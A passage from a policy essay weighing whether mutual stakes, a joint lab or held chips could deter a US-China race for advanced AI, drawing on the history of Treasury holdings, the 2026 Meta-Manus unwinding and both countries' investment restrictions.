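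The joint lab is meant to reduce *G* directly. For the original $400 billion stake to be enough, the lab would have to cut the extra chance of winning from ten percentage points to less than half a point. Hardly any stake would be necessary if it could do that, but the stake would do little to stop a secret project that could still gain a few points.

Sabotage would also lower the expected gain. Multiplying Delaney's second and third probabilities gives a 36% chance that a frightened rival attacks successfully and the leader backs down. Reducing the $5 trillion gain by 36% leaves $3.2 trillion, still a large temptation. The threat would have to deter mainly through *C*, by creating a risk of war that no sensible government would want to run, and that risk is also the best reason to look for a safer alternative.

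### What a contract could fix

China and the United States never designed their financial ties to keep the peace, so a carefully designed AI agreement could avoid some of the faults in those ties. It could define both the hostile acts and the penalties. For example, if one side trained a model above a certain size outside the joint lab, it could lose access to a specified group of chips.

It could also make the penalty hard to cancel. The closest precedent is the 2020 audit law, which set a deadline for delisting Chinese companies. A penalty written down in advance would frighten America's other lenders less than an unexpected asset freeze.

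Designers could make withdrawals harder to hide by choosing assets that inspectors can count. A large data center is harder to move than securities held through a Belgian custodian. Designers could also make the stakes mutual, which China's Treasury holdings never were, and have governments own them directly so that officials couldn't leave the losses to pension savers.

These improvements weaken any argument that AI stakes must fail because bonds did, but they depend on someone enforcing the contract. Schelling's companies benefit from their right to be sued because courts can hold them to their promises, and no court can make Washington or Beijing give up a data center. A third country could hold the chips, but to enforce the contract it would have to disable them against the wishes of a superpower. In a serious crisis it might choose a side instead. The countries where China may keep its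 hidden bonds did so when they joined the sanctions on Russia.

Patell and Guest point out that a promise leaders make sincerely can still fail, either because other people replace them or because the prospect of overwhelming power changes their minds. The US government went from Paulson's reassuring phone calls in 2008 to Trump's tariffs ten years later.

### Who would keep the stake alive?

China kept buying US bonds through years of disputes because the purchases kept the renminbi cheap, which helped its exporters. The purchases didn't depend on Beijing believing that lending to its rival was good for peace. An AI stake created only to restrain the two governments would lack that kind of commercial support, and politicians in both countries could attack it as a gift to the enemy.

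Some businesses would support closer AI ties. Nvidia wants Chinese customers, American startups like cheap Chinese models, and Chinese founders want American investors. But both governments have been overruling these businesses, most clearly in the case of Manus, an AI agent that can browse the internet and write reports for its users.

The company behind Manus began with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. It closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore after raising $75 million in a round led by the American investment firm Benchmark, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). Meta bought the company in December 2025 for more than $2 billion. China's main planning agency then ordered Meta to undo the purchase, even though the deal had closed and the company was no longer based in China.

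Meta complied, and by June 2026 it had cut its operational and data ties with Manus (Lee, 2026, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*). In July the Chinese technology company Tencent was in talks to become Manus's largest shareholder through a buyback, according to *Tencent seeks control of Manus* (Levi Li, 2026). The following month Manus told users that it would delete some of the data created since Meta's purchase, in a note quoted in *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

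The Manus case shows that a government can take back an AI stake after a sale, as a hostage arrangement requires. But Beijing objected to Meta's stake itself, even though Meta had done nothing hostile to China. A company that expects to lose its investment however it behaves has no extra reason to behave well, and its government has little reason to encourage further investment.

Washington also already restricts American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology. In October 2026 it proposed adding biotechnology, supercomputing and hypersonic systems (*China calls on US to drop proposed expansion of outbound investment restrictions*, 2026). Bessent said the aim was to stop adversaries "from using U.S. investment to develop critical technologies" (Stan, *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*, 2026). An American share in a Chinese AI lab, the natural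 counterpart to Bostrom's Chinese share in an American one, is close to what the existing rules are meant to prevent.

A joint lab would face further obstacles in China. Rules that took effect on 1 June 2026 let the authorities review transfers of technology and staff abroad, and could require extra approvals for joint ventures, licensing and cross-border research (China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026)). In October, Beijing proposed export limits on 23 AI technologies, including some models with more than 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Goldstein and Salib want researchers from both countries to exchange ideas freely and regard leaks between the two sides as a benefit, but both governments now treat such leaks as a threat.

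The two leaders could change these rules if they wanted a joint lab, and they have suspended trade restrictions before when each got something in return. So far they have agreed on much less. After their Beijing summit in May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold an official dialogue on AI, and Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. A Carnegie Endowment essay (2026) recommends similarly modest goals, an approach it calls "AI safety in parallel". Under this approach, each country could work on safety without giving its rival any shares, models or chips, but either could also quit without losing any.
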